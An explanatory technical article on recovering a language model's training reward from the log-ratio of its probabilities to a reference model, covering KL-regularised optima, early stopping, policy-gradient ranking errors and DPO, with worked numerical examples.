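# Why unconverged and multi-stage training breaks inversion of a language model's objective

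## How a reward is calculated from a trained model and its reference

A language model takes the words so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software produces a reply by drawing one token after another. After its first training, on a very large body of text, a model can do little more than continue documents. Developers turn it into an assistant or a problem solver through further rounds. In many of these rounds, a procedure gives each reply a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

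Outsiders can rarely see the reward, but they can often obtain the models from before and after training. If the training was of one particular kind and reached its exact end point, a short formula recovers the reward from the two models' probabilities. Inverting the objective means applying this formula.

Calculating a reward from a trained model and its reference would help anyone who has to work out what a developer trained a model to do. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compared the logits of fine-tuned models (the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities) with those of the models they started from. In models with deliberately planted biases, a single pass over general text turned up words related to roughly a third of those biases. Comparing a model before and after training therefore clearly gives information about the training, but whether it also gives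 the reward depends on conditions that real training seldom meets.

### Policy, reward and reference

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, a policy is a rule for selecting actions. Here the language model is the policy and a complete response is the action. π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026).

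The reward r(x,y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x. The intended reward is the one the developers' training procedure used for scoring, whether or not it measured what they hoped. It often comes from a reward model, a second network fitted to human judgements about which of two responses is better. A verifier reward comes instead from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one version for programs that gives 1 to code that passes every test and 0 to everything else.

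Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training only maximises the reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on the few that tie for the top, even if the reward measures quality perfectly. In practice, the text loses fluency and variety. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref. This is usually the model from which the training stage began. In the textbook pipeline, that model is produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses.

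The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x)·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

It is zero when the two models agree on every response and positive otherwise. Because the average runs over the policy's own responses, this is the reverse KL; the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's responses and behaves differently. Training then aims to maximise

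J(π) = expected reward under π − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where β is a positive number that sets the price of departure. A small β lets a modest gain in reward pay for a large move away from the reference.

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers approximate this objective with practical algorithms such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others in the group.

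### Deriving the optimum and turning it round

The policy that maximises J has a closed form. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) traces this form to earlier work on control theory. The derivation below follows *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which made the result familiar to people who train language models. It treats one prompt at a time, so we temporarily omit x from the notation.

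Both parts of J are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit into one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y)·( r(y) − β·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) )

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ_y π(y)·log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is the denominator, which is positive but does not sum to one over all responses and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own total, Z = Σ_y π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β), repairs that and defines a new policy:

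π_opt(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π_opt the objective becomes

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π_opt. So π_opt, the KL-regularised optimum, is the only maximiser. Korbak and colleagues interpret π_opt as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the weight of evidence for each response.

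Taking logarithms of π_opt and solving for the reward gives the inversion:

r(x,y) = β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the extracted reward. Anyone with both models can compute it for a given response by running that response through each of them. The second term is out of reach, because Z(x) adds up every possible response: with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 responses that are 100 tokens long. Fortunately Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the formula for one response from the formula for another response to the same prompt, and β·log Z(x) disappears:

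r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β·log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β·log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) relies on this cancellation. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual statistical model of human choice, makes the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ depend only on the difference between the rewards of the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the rewards in that model with the log-ratios and trained the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Inversion uses the same log-ratios to measure a finished model.

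### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and β is 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| exp(r/β) | 1 | 7.389 | 7.389 |
| Reference × exp(r/β) | 0.600 | 2.217 | 0.739 |
| Optimum, after dividing by Z = 3.556 | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 |
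| Extracted reward, β·log(π/π_ref) | −0.634 | 0.366 | 0.366 |

Each extracted reward is lower than the original (0, 1 and 1 for A, B and C) by the same constant, β·log Z = 0.634. B and C therefore still exceed A by exactly 1, and adding the constant to each entry in the last row restores the original rewards.

The optimum has a J of 0.634, higher than either extreme. Staying at the reference gives an expected reward of 0.4 and no penalty, so J is 0.4. Putting all probability on B gives a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.602 for departing from the reference, so J is slightly lower, at 0.398.

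The example also shows why the formula must include the reference. At the optimum, B is three times as likely as C, though both earned the same reward. This is because B was already three times as likely in the reference. Anyone who inferred reward from the trained model's probabilities alone would wrongly conclude that training favoured B over C.

### What the formula cannot see even when everything works

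Even at the exact optimum, the policy leaves two things about the reward undetermined. The first is a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies every term in the numerator of π_opt, and Z, by the same factor, so the policy does not change. Recovered rewards can therefore be compared between two responses to the same prompt, but not between a response to a chemistry question and a response to a request for a poem. If the reward came from human comparisons, the constant was already meaningless, because such data fix a reward only up to a shift for each prompt (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

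The two models' probabilities also don't determine β or the scale of the reward, because the optimum depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β. Halving the rewards in the example to 0, 0.5 and 0.5 and halving β to 0.25 leaves the exponents at 0, 2 and 2, so the optimum is still 0.169, 0.623 and 0.208. The log-ratios of B and A differ by 2. Multiplying that difference by the true β of 0.5 gives a reward gap of 1, but a guess of 0.1 for β would give a gap of 0.2, and a guess of 5 would give a gap of 10.

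Guesses that far apart are reasonable. In one experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO models with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, a hundredfold range. Papers also define β differently. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the reward by β in the exponent and divides the penalty by β, so the example's 0.5 would be 2 in its notation.

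Without β, an investigator can still recover the order of the answers by reward, any ties between them, and the relative sizes of the gaps. The gaps can also be compared across prompts if the same β applied to every prompt. However, the investigator can't tell a strong reward under a tight penalty from a weak reward under a loose one.

### Why the formula never signals failure

Unlike an ordinary measuring method, the inversion formula gives no sign when its assumptions fail. It has no equivalent of the large residuals left by a straight line fitted to curved data. Let π be any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as the reference, however it was produced, and define a reward as r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Then π_ref·exp(r/β) equals π, which already sums to one, so Z is 1 and π is the KL-regularised optimum for this reward.

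Every such policy is the perfect result of training on some reward. Yamashita and colleagues state that a policy with fixed weights already maximises the reward given by its own log-ratio. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) give a version for single tokens in *From r to $Q^*$* and warn that the corresponding reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The condition that probabilities be positive excludes very little, because language models compute token probabilities with a function that never gives exactly zero.

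The formula also gives rewards for a made-up policy that no training produced. If such a policy assigns A, B and C the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, then with the same reference and β = 0.5 the extracted rewards are −0.091, −0.203 and 0.549. C beats A by 0.64, and A beats B by 0.11. These rewards look as plausible as those extracted from the real optimum.

The mathematics predates its use on language models. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied multi-step decision problems in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. They proved that for any policy with positive probabilities, and any values assigned to the situations the agent can be in, exactly one reward makes that policy optimal with those values. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for the compatible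 rewards that contains one arbitrary function. When a whole response counts as a single action, that function reduces to an arbitrary constant for each prompt. *IR$^3$* (2026) fits a separate reward network to samples from the two models, but several rewards can still produce the same policy.

Cao and colleagues also give an informal counting argument that explains why there is no residual. Three answers have three rewards, or two once the constant drops out. The three probabilities must sum to one, so only two of them are independent. Two unknowns can always fit two observations exactly, which leaves no third observation to test the fit.

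Christian and colleagues used this generality to calculate the reward that would have turned Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, although nobody had trained Llama from Gemma. For a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, "Freedom" ranked first in the whole shared vocabulary and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting mark. They had to multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two models' probabilities, because the raw log-ratio gave extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The result describes a real difference between the two models, but not a reward that anyone used. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they compared.

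The safest reading of a log-ratio is therefore that it shows what changed between the two models. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ratio π/π_ref, once normalised, describes the information that would update one model into the other. This result requires only that both models have positive probabilities everywhere. Concluding that the log-ratio shows what the developers rewarded requires further assumptions about how the change came about, and evidence for those assumptions has to come from outside the formula.

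### The assumptions

Suppose that developers did train on an intended reward r, but that the resulting policy π is not quite π_opt. Splitting the log-ratio in two gives an exact account of the extracted reward:

β·log(π/π_ref) = r − β·log Z + β·log(π/π_opt)

The last term is the error, which differs between responses and so does not cancel when they are compared. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) derives a token-by-token version, in which the log-ratio equals the reward, minus a constant, plus a sum of errors that vanish at the optimum. An investigator can compute only the log-ratio, and cannot tell from it how much is reward and how much is error.

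For the extracted reward to match the intended one, up to a constant for each prompt, six things have to be true.

1. Training reached the optimum. If it stopped short, the extracted reward mixes the intended reward with the distance still to go.
2. The penalty was the exact reverse KL. A different penalty has a different optimum, and the formula then inverts an equation that the training never solved; GRPO as developers run it, for one, settles at another point. In an extreme case from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a term in the loss contained the reference's probabilities, but changing them would not have changed the update at all.
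3. The investigator knows β. Without it the scale of the reward is arbitrary.
4. The investigator has the true reference, and it stayed fixed throughout. A substitute adds β·log(true reference/substitute) to the extracted reward of every response, so differences between the two references pass for reward.
5. A single reward produced the whole change. If several rewards or several kinds of training acted in turn, the formula returns one number for their combined effect and does not separate them.
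6. The policy class contains the optimum, meaning that some setting of the network's weights would reproduce π_opt. Korbak and colleagues warn that the optimum may lie outside what such a network can represent, and in that case even training that has fully converged leaves an error.

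## When stopping early changes only the scale of the reward

Developers stop training when the scores level off, the money runs out or the text starts to deteriorate. None of these means that the policy has reached the KL-regularised optimum. In one safety-training run, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used a penalty of β = 0.01 and stopped at step 200 of a 300-step schedule.

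With one idealised training method, stopping early does little damage to the inversion. Every extracted reward is the intended reward multiplied by the same factor, plus the usual constant for each prompt, so the ranking of the answers to a prompt and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards stay the same.

### Training without a penalty

The idealised method is mirror ascent. Each step finds the policy that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the current policy π_k:

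expected reward under π − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_k)

where η is the step size. This is the KL-regularised problem again, with π_k as the reference and 1/η in place of β, so it has the same kind of solution:

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y)·exp(η·r(y))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Natural policy gradient is a form of gradient ascent that measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities instead of its weights. It takes exactly the same step if the policy has a separate adjustable number for every response.

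Each step multiplies a response's probability by exp(ηr) and then rescales. After k steps from a starting policy π_0, the factors have accumulated to exp(kηr), so

log(π_k/π_0) = k·η·r − a constant for each prompt

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same path. At the KL-regularised optimum, the log-ratio is r/β minus a constant. This matches the log-ratio after k steps when β = 1/(kη), so that is the effective β of a run stopped after k steps. Early stopping therefore acts as an implicit KL penalty. The training has no explicit penalty for leaving π_0, but after every step the policy is the exact optimum for some KL penalty, which weakens as training continues.

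In the example with answers A, B and C, steps of 0.1 give the following policies.

| Steps | Effective β | A | B | C | Extracted gap between B and A, using β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.476 | 0.393 | 0.131 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.356 | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.169 | 0.623 | 0.208 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.027 | 0.730 | 0.243 | 2 |

Twenty steps reproduce the optimum for β = 0.5. B and C have equal extracted rewards in every row, as they should.

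Early stopping matches an explicit penalty exactly here because expected reward is a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities, so every step applies the same reward r. For other objectives, it only approximates an explicit penalty. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses this approximation to explain why a few steps of mirror descent estimated the weights of a mixture better than running the method to convergence.

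### Training with a penalty

Now suppose that developers do penalise departure from the reference, with weight β, and start from the reference itself. The quantity that drives each step is then the reward minus the penalty that the response has already built up:

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k·exp( η·( r − β·log(π_k/π_ref) ) )

Write L_k for log(π_k/π_ref). Taking logarithms and leaving out constants gives

L_{k+1} = (1 − ηβ)·L_k + η·r

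L_0 is zero, so L_1 is ηr and L_2 is ηr·(1 + (1 − ηβ)). The terms form a geometric series, and multiplying its sum by β gives the extracted reward:

β·L_k = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^k)·r − a constant for each prompt

If ηβ is between 0 and 1, the factor in front of r rises from 0 towards 1. With β = 0.5 and η = 0.1, each step covers 5% of the remaining distance. Ten steps give a factor of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40, so B appears to beat A by 0.40 instead of 1. It takes 45 steps to reach 0.90 and 90 steps to reach 0.99.

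The effective β is the true β divided by this factor, which makes it about 1.25 after ten steps. When kηβ is small, the factor is close to kηβ and the effective β is close to 1/(kη), its value with no penalty. The scale of the log-ratios then depends almost not at all on the β that developers publish. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained some models with β = 0.001. They calculate that with this β and a reward gap of 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by e^1000, or about 2 × 10^434. If a run ended with a log-ratio gap of 5 instead of 1,000, its effective β would be 0.2, and multiplying the log-ratio gap by the published 0.001 would give a reward gap of 0.005 instead of 1.

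Near the optimum, the reward and the penalty almost cancel, so the steps shrink. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes something similar in long penalised runs, where the KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates became smaller.

L_k stays proportional to r even if the step size or the penalty changes during training. The coefficient of r in L_k, c_k, follows c_{k+1} = (1 − η_k·β_k)·c_k + η_k, which is the same for every response. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) lowers β in proportion to a shrinking learning rate so that the policy can keep drifting from the reference. If the steps were exact, an investigator could still recover the ranking from such a run, but using the published starting value of β would give the wrong scale.

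One known reward gap is enough to fix the scale. If a verifier gave 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones, and the log-ratio gap between them is 0.8, the effective β is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The learning rate in a training configuration can't be used as η, because it scales changes in the network's weights rather than in its log-probabilities.

### KL budgets and stopping rules

Developers can also fix how far the policy may move and let β follow. A KL budget is an upper limit on KL(π‖π_ref), usually averaged over prompts. A target-KL stopping rule ends training when the measured KL reaches a chosen value. (Some software uses "target KL" for a limit on how far the policy moves from the version that generated the current batch, which restrains each update but not the total distance.)

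The policy that maximises reward within a KL limit is also a KL-regularised optimum. The limit introduces a Lagrange multiplier, which measures the extra reward allowed by one more unit of KL. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that this multiplier corresponds to β in the penalised problem. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that some algorithms adjust such a multiplier by gradient descent during training.

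A budget on average KL has one multiplier, so an exact solution would apply the same β to every prompt. Stopping at an average KL does not guarantee that solution. In the example, the reference gives a rewarded answer 40% of the time. Suppose it does so only 5% of the time on a second, harder prompt, again with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.5 on both prompts, the KL is 0.39 nats on the first and 0.28 on the second, for an average of 0.34 (nats are the unit of KL with natural logarithms). An effective β of 1 on the first prompt and 0.39 on the second gives the same average, with a KL of 0.12 nats on the first and 0.56 on the second.

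In that uneven case, the log-ratio for correct answers exceeds that for wrong ones by 1 on the first prompt and by 2.54 on the second. Anyone who compared the two prompts would conclude that the developers rewarded success on the second, harder prompt two and a half times as strongly, even though the reward was identical. Within each prompt, the extracted rewards are still correct up to scale.

In practice, β is likely to vary across prompts. Training may use some prompts more often than others. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of samples, and Jia and colleagues calculate that this makes the target about 1.5 times as sharp when one or seven of eight samples are correct as when four are. *ARES* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varies the KL budget with the difficulty of the problem. Giving every prompt the same budget would not equalise β either.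 If the reference is already right 90% of the time, a policy can become right every time with a KL divergence of only 0.11 nats, so a budget of 0.39 nats would never constrain it.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, trained a policy under a limit on total KL. The policy played a teacher in a 256-token conversation and received reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. They first tried a fixed penalty per token, but it became negligible beside the reward once the policy found a high-reward strategy, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the policy from learning at all. So they built a network that kept the total KL within 10 or 20 nats. With the 20-nat limit, the policy used a large share of the KL early on, when it switched to empty replies, and then stayed silent while adding almost no more. The later empty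 replies therefore have log-ratios near zero, even though they continued to receive reward.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. This shifts the output distribution away from the reference model without any training.

Let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that score no higher than y. Ignoring ties, y can come from any of the n draws, and the other n − 1 must all score lower. This multiplies the probability of y by n·u^(n−1), so the log-ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log u. Averaging over the returned responses gives

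KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Ties reduce the KL, so in general this is an upper bound. It grows slowly with the number of draws, from 5.9 nats at 1,000 draws to 10 nats at 60,000.

The log-ratio here depends on a response's rank, not the size of its reward. If B and C earned 100 instead of 1, best-of-n would make the same choices. If a model learned to imitate best-of-n outputs perfectly, inverting it would recover the ranking of the answers but get the relative sizes of the reward gaps wrong. Whether the recovered reward is proportional to the true reward therefore depends on how training changed the policy, as well as how much.

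### Penalties and early stopping in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared KL penalties with early stopping in real training runs, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. "Proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from these labels, and policy training used only the proxy's scores. To study penalties, the researchers trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size at several penalty strengths. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

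When the researchers plotted gold scores against KL divergence from the starting model, the runs followed the same curve whatever the size of the KL penalty. A penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, which they likened to early stopping.

This finding is weaker than the equivalence derived above. Under exact mirror ascent, a penalised and an unpenalised run at the same KL are the same policy, so they should have the same proxy score. In the experiment, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores at a given KL, so the policies must have differed. The proxy was also the reward that an inversion would be meant to recover. Gao and colleagues warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

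Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Exact mirror ascent starts the same way, with KL close to (kη)²/2 times the variance of the reward under the reference. But KL grows with the square of any small change in the policy, so a policy moving steadily in some other direction would show the same growth. Reinforcement learning also reached a far higher KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the researchers advised against using KL to compare amounts of optimisation across methods.

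Some more recent training runs moved the model very little from its reference. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to looped language models, which pass their input through the same layers several times. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, KL from the reference rose from 0.013 over the first 20 steps to 0.084 over the last 20. In a run on the harder MATH problems, it reached only 0.003. In four more runs with a learning rate of 10^−6, it was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps.

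The quadratic approximation turns such figures into a rough effective β. Take a prompt that the reference answers correctly half the time, so that the variance of a verifier reward is 0.25. A KL of 0.0002 for the whole response then means that kη is 0.04 and the effective β is 25. Correct answers would lead wrong ones by a log-ratio of only 0.04. (Training software often reports KL per token, and in that case the movement per response would be larger.)

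### What the equivalence requires

The results above about scale all assume exact mirror steps. An exact step needs the reward of every possible response, a way to adjust each response's probability independently, and the same η for all responses to a prompt. In practice, training scores only a few sampled responses, and all responses share the network's weights, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

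*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a typical policy gradient step points towards the same kind of target as a mirror step, namely the sampling policy multiplied by an exponential of the reward. A single gradient step usually doesn't reach that target, and *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that unfinished steps add drift away from the exact path.

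Huang and colleagues calculate how accurate each step must be for a more modest guarantee. For the A, B and C example with 20 steps, their condition requires each new policy to be within about four millionths of a nat of its exact target. Meeting this condition ensures that reward improves at nearly the ideal rate and that, on most prompts, the best responses keep at least half of their original probability. It does not ensure that log-ratios stay proportional to reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so less accurate training may still do well.

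Jia and colleagues suggest checking individual updates by measuring how much each one changed the log-odds between the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt. After an exact mirror step, dividing the score gap by this change gives the same ratio for any pair of responses to that prompt. After a practical update, the ratio applies only to the pair used to calculate it. It can be negative, which means the update favoured the lower-scoring response.

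Training runs that should be equivalent can also produce different policies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared repeated rounds of penalised training, each using the latest policy as its reference, with a single round at a lower β. In theory, k exact rounds at β match one round at β/k, by the same algebra as mirror ascent. The two procedures reached matching scores on the reward model, but the repeated rounds achieved a significantly higher true reward.

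Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient ascent leaves the mirror-ascent path even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for each response. It can distort more than the scale of the reward.

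## When incomplete training changes the ranking of answers

If mirror ascent is stopped early, an investigator can still recover everything about the reward except its scale. But most reinforcement learning for language models builds on the ordinary policy gradient, where an answer that earned less reward can end up with a higher extracted reward than an answer to the same prompt that earned more. Preference training with DPO can also reverse the order, for different reasons.

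### The ordinary policy gradient

Give each answer y its own adjustable number z(y), called a logit, and let π(y) be exp(z(y)) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all answers. Raising z(y) raises π(y) at the rate π(y)·(1 − π(y)). It lowers the probability of every other answer y′ at the rate π(y)·π(y′), because the probabilities must still sum to one. Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives the effect on expected reward:

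∂(expected reward)/∂z(y) = π(y)·( r(y) − mean reward )

A step of size η adds η times this quantity to z(y). The log-ratio to the starting policy is then the change in z(y) minus a constant shared by all answers, so ranking the answers by extracted reward gives the same order as ranking them by logit change.

A mirror step would add η·r(y). The gradient step has an extra factor of π(y), because training samples from the policy and so updates on common answers more often than rare ones. Here is the first step in the example with answers A, B and C, with η = 1.

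| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Logit change if the rewards are 0, 1, 1 | −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Logit change if the rewards are 0, 0.8, 1 | −0.204 | 0.138 | 0.066 |

When B and C have equal rewards, the extracted reward ranks B above C. It still does when B's reward is 0.8 and C's is 1, even though C is now the better answer. B is three times as likely as C, so C's margin over the mean reward would have to be three times B's for the two to tie, but C's margin is only 0.66 and B's is 0.46. The distortion reverses among answers that score below the mean, where the likelier of two equally bad answers falls faster.

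The reversal can last for most of a run. If training with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 continues in small, exact steps, B's extracted reward stays above C's until the expected reward has risen from 0.34 to about 0.81. Inverting any checkpoint before that point would give the wrong order. If B and C earn the same reward, each step widens the false gap between their extracted rewards, because B remains more likely than C.

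A KL penalty doesn't prevent the ranking error at the start of training, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the reference policy and the first step is the same with or without it. Later, the penalty pulls the policy towards the KL-regularised optimum, where the order is correct. In this example, the ranking error in a penalised run comes from stopping too soon.

### How training on one response moves others

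In a real language model, where all responses share the network's weights, a small step on the expected reward gives

change in log π(y) ≈ η·Σ_y′ π(y′)·( r(y′) − mean reward )·K(y, y′)

K(y, y′) is the inner product of the gradients of log π(y) and log π(y′) with respect to the weights. It is positive when raising the probability of one response also raises that of the other.

After a short run, the extracted reward of a response is therefore a blend of the rewards of many responses, weighted by how often training sampled them and how closely they are tied to it in the network. If a wrong solution differs by one digit from a correct solution that the model often produces, training reinforces nearly all of its tokens, so its extracted reward may be high even if the verifier gives it 0. Training may barely raise the probability of a correct solution that uses an unusual method. Longer training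 can separate such cases if the policy samples them often enough.

### Prompts that give no training signal

The gradient formula uses the reward only as a difference from the mean. If every response the model is likely to produce earns the same reward, these differences are zero and the policy doesn't change, even if that reward is low.

*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for neural networks, in which the size of a prompt's expected gradient is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its reward. The paper extends the result to PPO. Optimisers that rescale the gradient don't solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts whose reward varies little still contribute almost nothing to it.

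They then looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of text-generation tasks, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the seven datasets contained a considerable number of prompts with a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. In NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the pretrained model often continued the text instead of answering. NarrativeQA prompts with more initial variation in reward had larger changes in reward during reinforcement learning (a correlation of 0.48). With supervised fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.05.

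Poor exploration could also explain that pattern, since a model can't learn from good answers that it never samples. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few labels that they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs where the model's initial labels were equally bad, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum. The experiments used small to moderate models and no rewards learned from human feedback, but the bound isn't limited to models of that size.

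An extracted reward may be near zero for every response to a prompt because the developers scored the responses equally, or because the model never produced the responses that would have scored differently. Suppose that a verifier gives 1 to correct answers and the reference model is right once in 1,000 attempts. In GRPO with eight samples per prompt, all eight then fail 99.2% of the time, and each gets a relative score of zero. At the optimum for β = 0.5, the log-ratio would be 2 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, but after an ordinary run the difference may be close to zero. Sampling from the reference model helps to distinguish the two explanations. If none of the samples show the behaviour in question, a flat extracted reward is weak evidence that the developers were indifferent to it.

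### DPO without a finite optimum

DPO trains on pairs, so it always has something to compare. Write m for the extracted reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss on the pair is

−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m))

If a share α of raters prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when the gap m satisfies σ(m) = α, so m = log(α/(1 − α)). A 75% majority gives a gap of 1.1, and a 90% majority gives 2.2. If everyone prefers the first response, α is 1 and the minimum is at infinity. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states this when describing the ideal predictor.

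Most datasets record a single label for each pair of answers, so a pair on which people would split 60 to 40 contributes the same loss as one on which they would all agree. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that treating one label as a certain preference sends the reward gap to infinity, and the policy then overfits regardless of the weight of the KL term.

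The stopping time then sets the size of the extracted reward. If gradient descent acts on one such pair alone, m grows at a rate k·σ(−m), where k measures how quickly the network can separate the two responses. Solving this gives

m + exp(m) = 1 + k·t

The gap is 2.2 when k·t is 10, 4.6 when it is 100 and 6.9 when it is 1,000. Making either the training time or k ten times as large adds about 2.3 to the gap. A pair of answers that is easy for the network to distinguish can therefore look more strongly preferred than one where people's preference was stronger.

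Incomplete training can still preserve the direction of a preference. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) proves that, under its conditions on the data, DPO's extracted reward orders every training pair correctly within a finite time. At that point, the reward gaps between the two answers in each pair are all within a constant factor of one another, so they carry limited information about how strong each preference is.

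Other losses have finite minima but don't recover the sizes of preferences either. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared one that keeps log-ratios from growing without bound. For a pair with one label, the target for the log-ratio gap is 1/(2β), so the extracted gap is 0.5 for every such pair, however strong the preference was.

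### Why preference training seldom reverses the reference's ranking

Even after preference training, a model can give rejected responses more probability than preferred ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which π gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They tested four open chat models, trained with DPO or reinforcement learning, and found accuracies below 60% on most of the common preference datasets they tried.

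They compared these figures with the accuracy of an idealised policy that had reached the exact optimum. For that policy,

π(preferred)/π(rejected) = π_ref(preferred)/π_ref(rejected) × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

The comparison needs the share of raters on each side, so it uses validation data from AlpacaFarm, where four people had judged each pair. The table gives the median idealised accuracy across five values of β from 0.01 to 10, because β was not known for every model. "Per token" means that the accuracy is calculated from the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which reduces the disadvantage of long responses.

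| Model | Accuracy | Idealised | Accuracy, per token | Idealised, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The shortfall ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. Training also changed the rankings very little. On the same data without length correction, Tulu 2 scored 41.9% before DPO and 42.1% after it.

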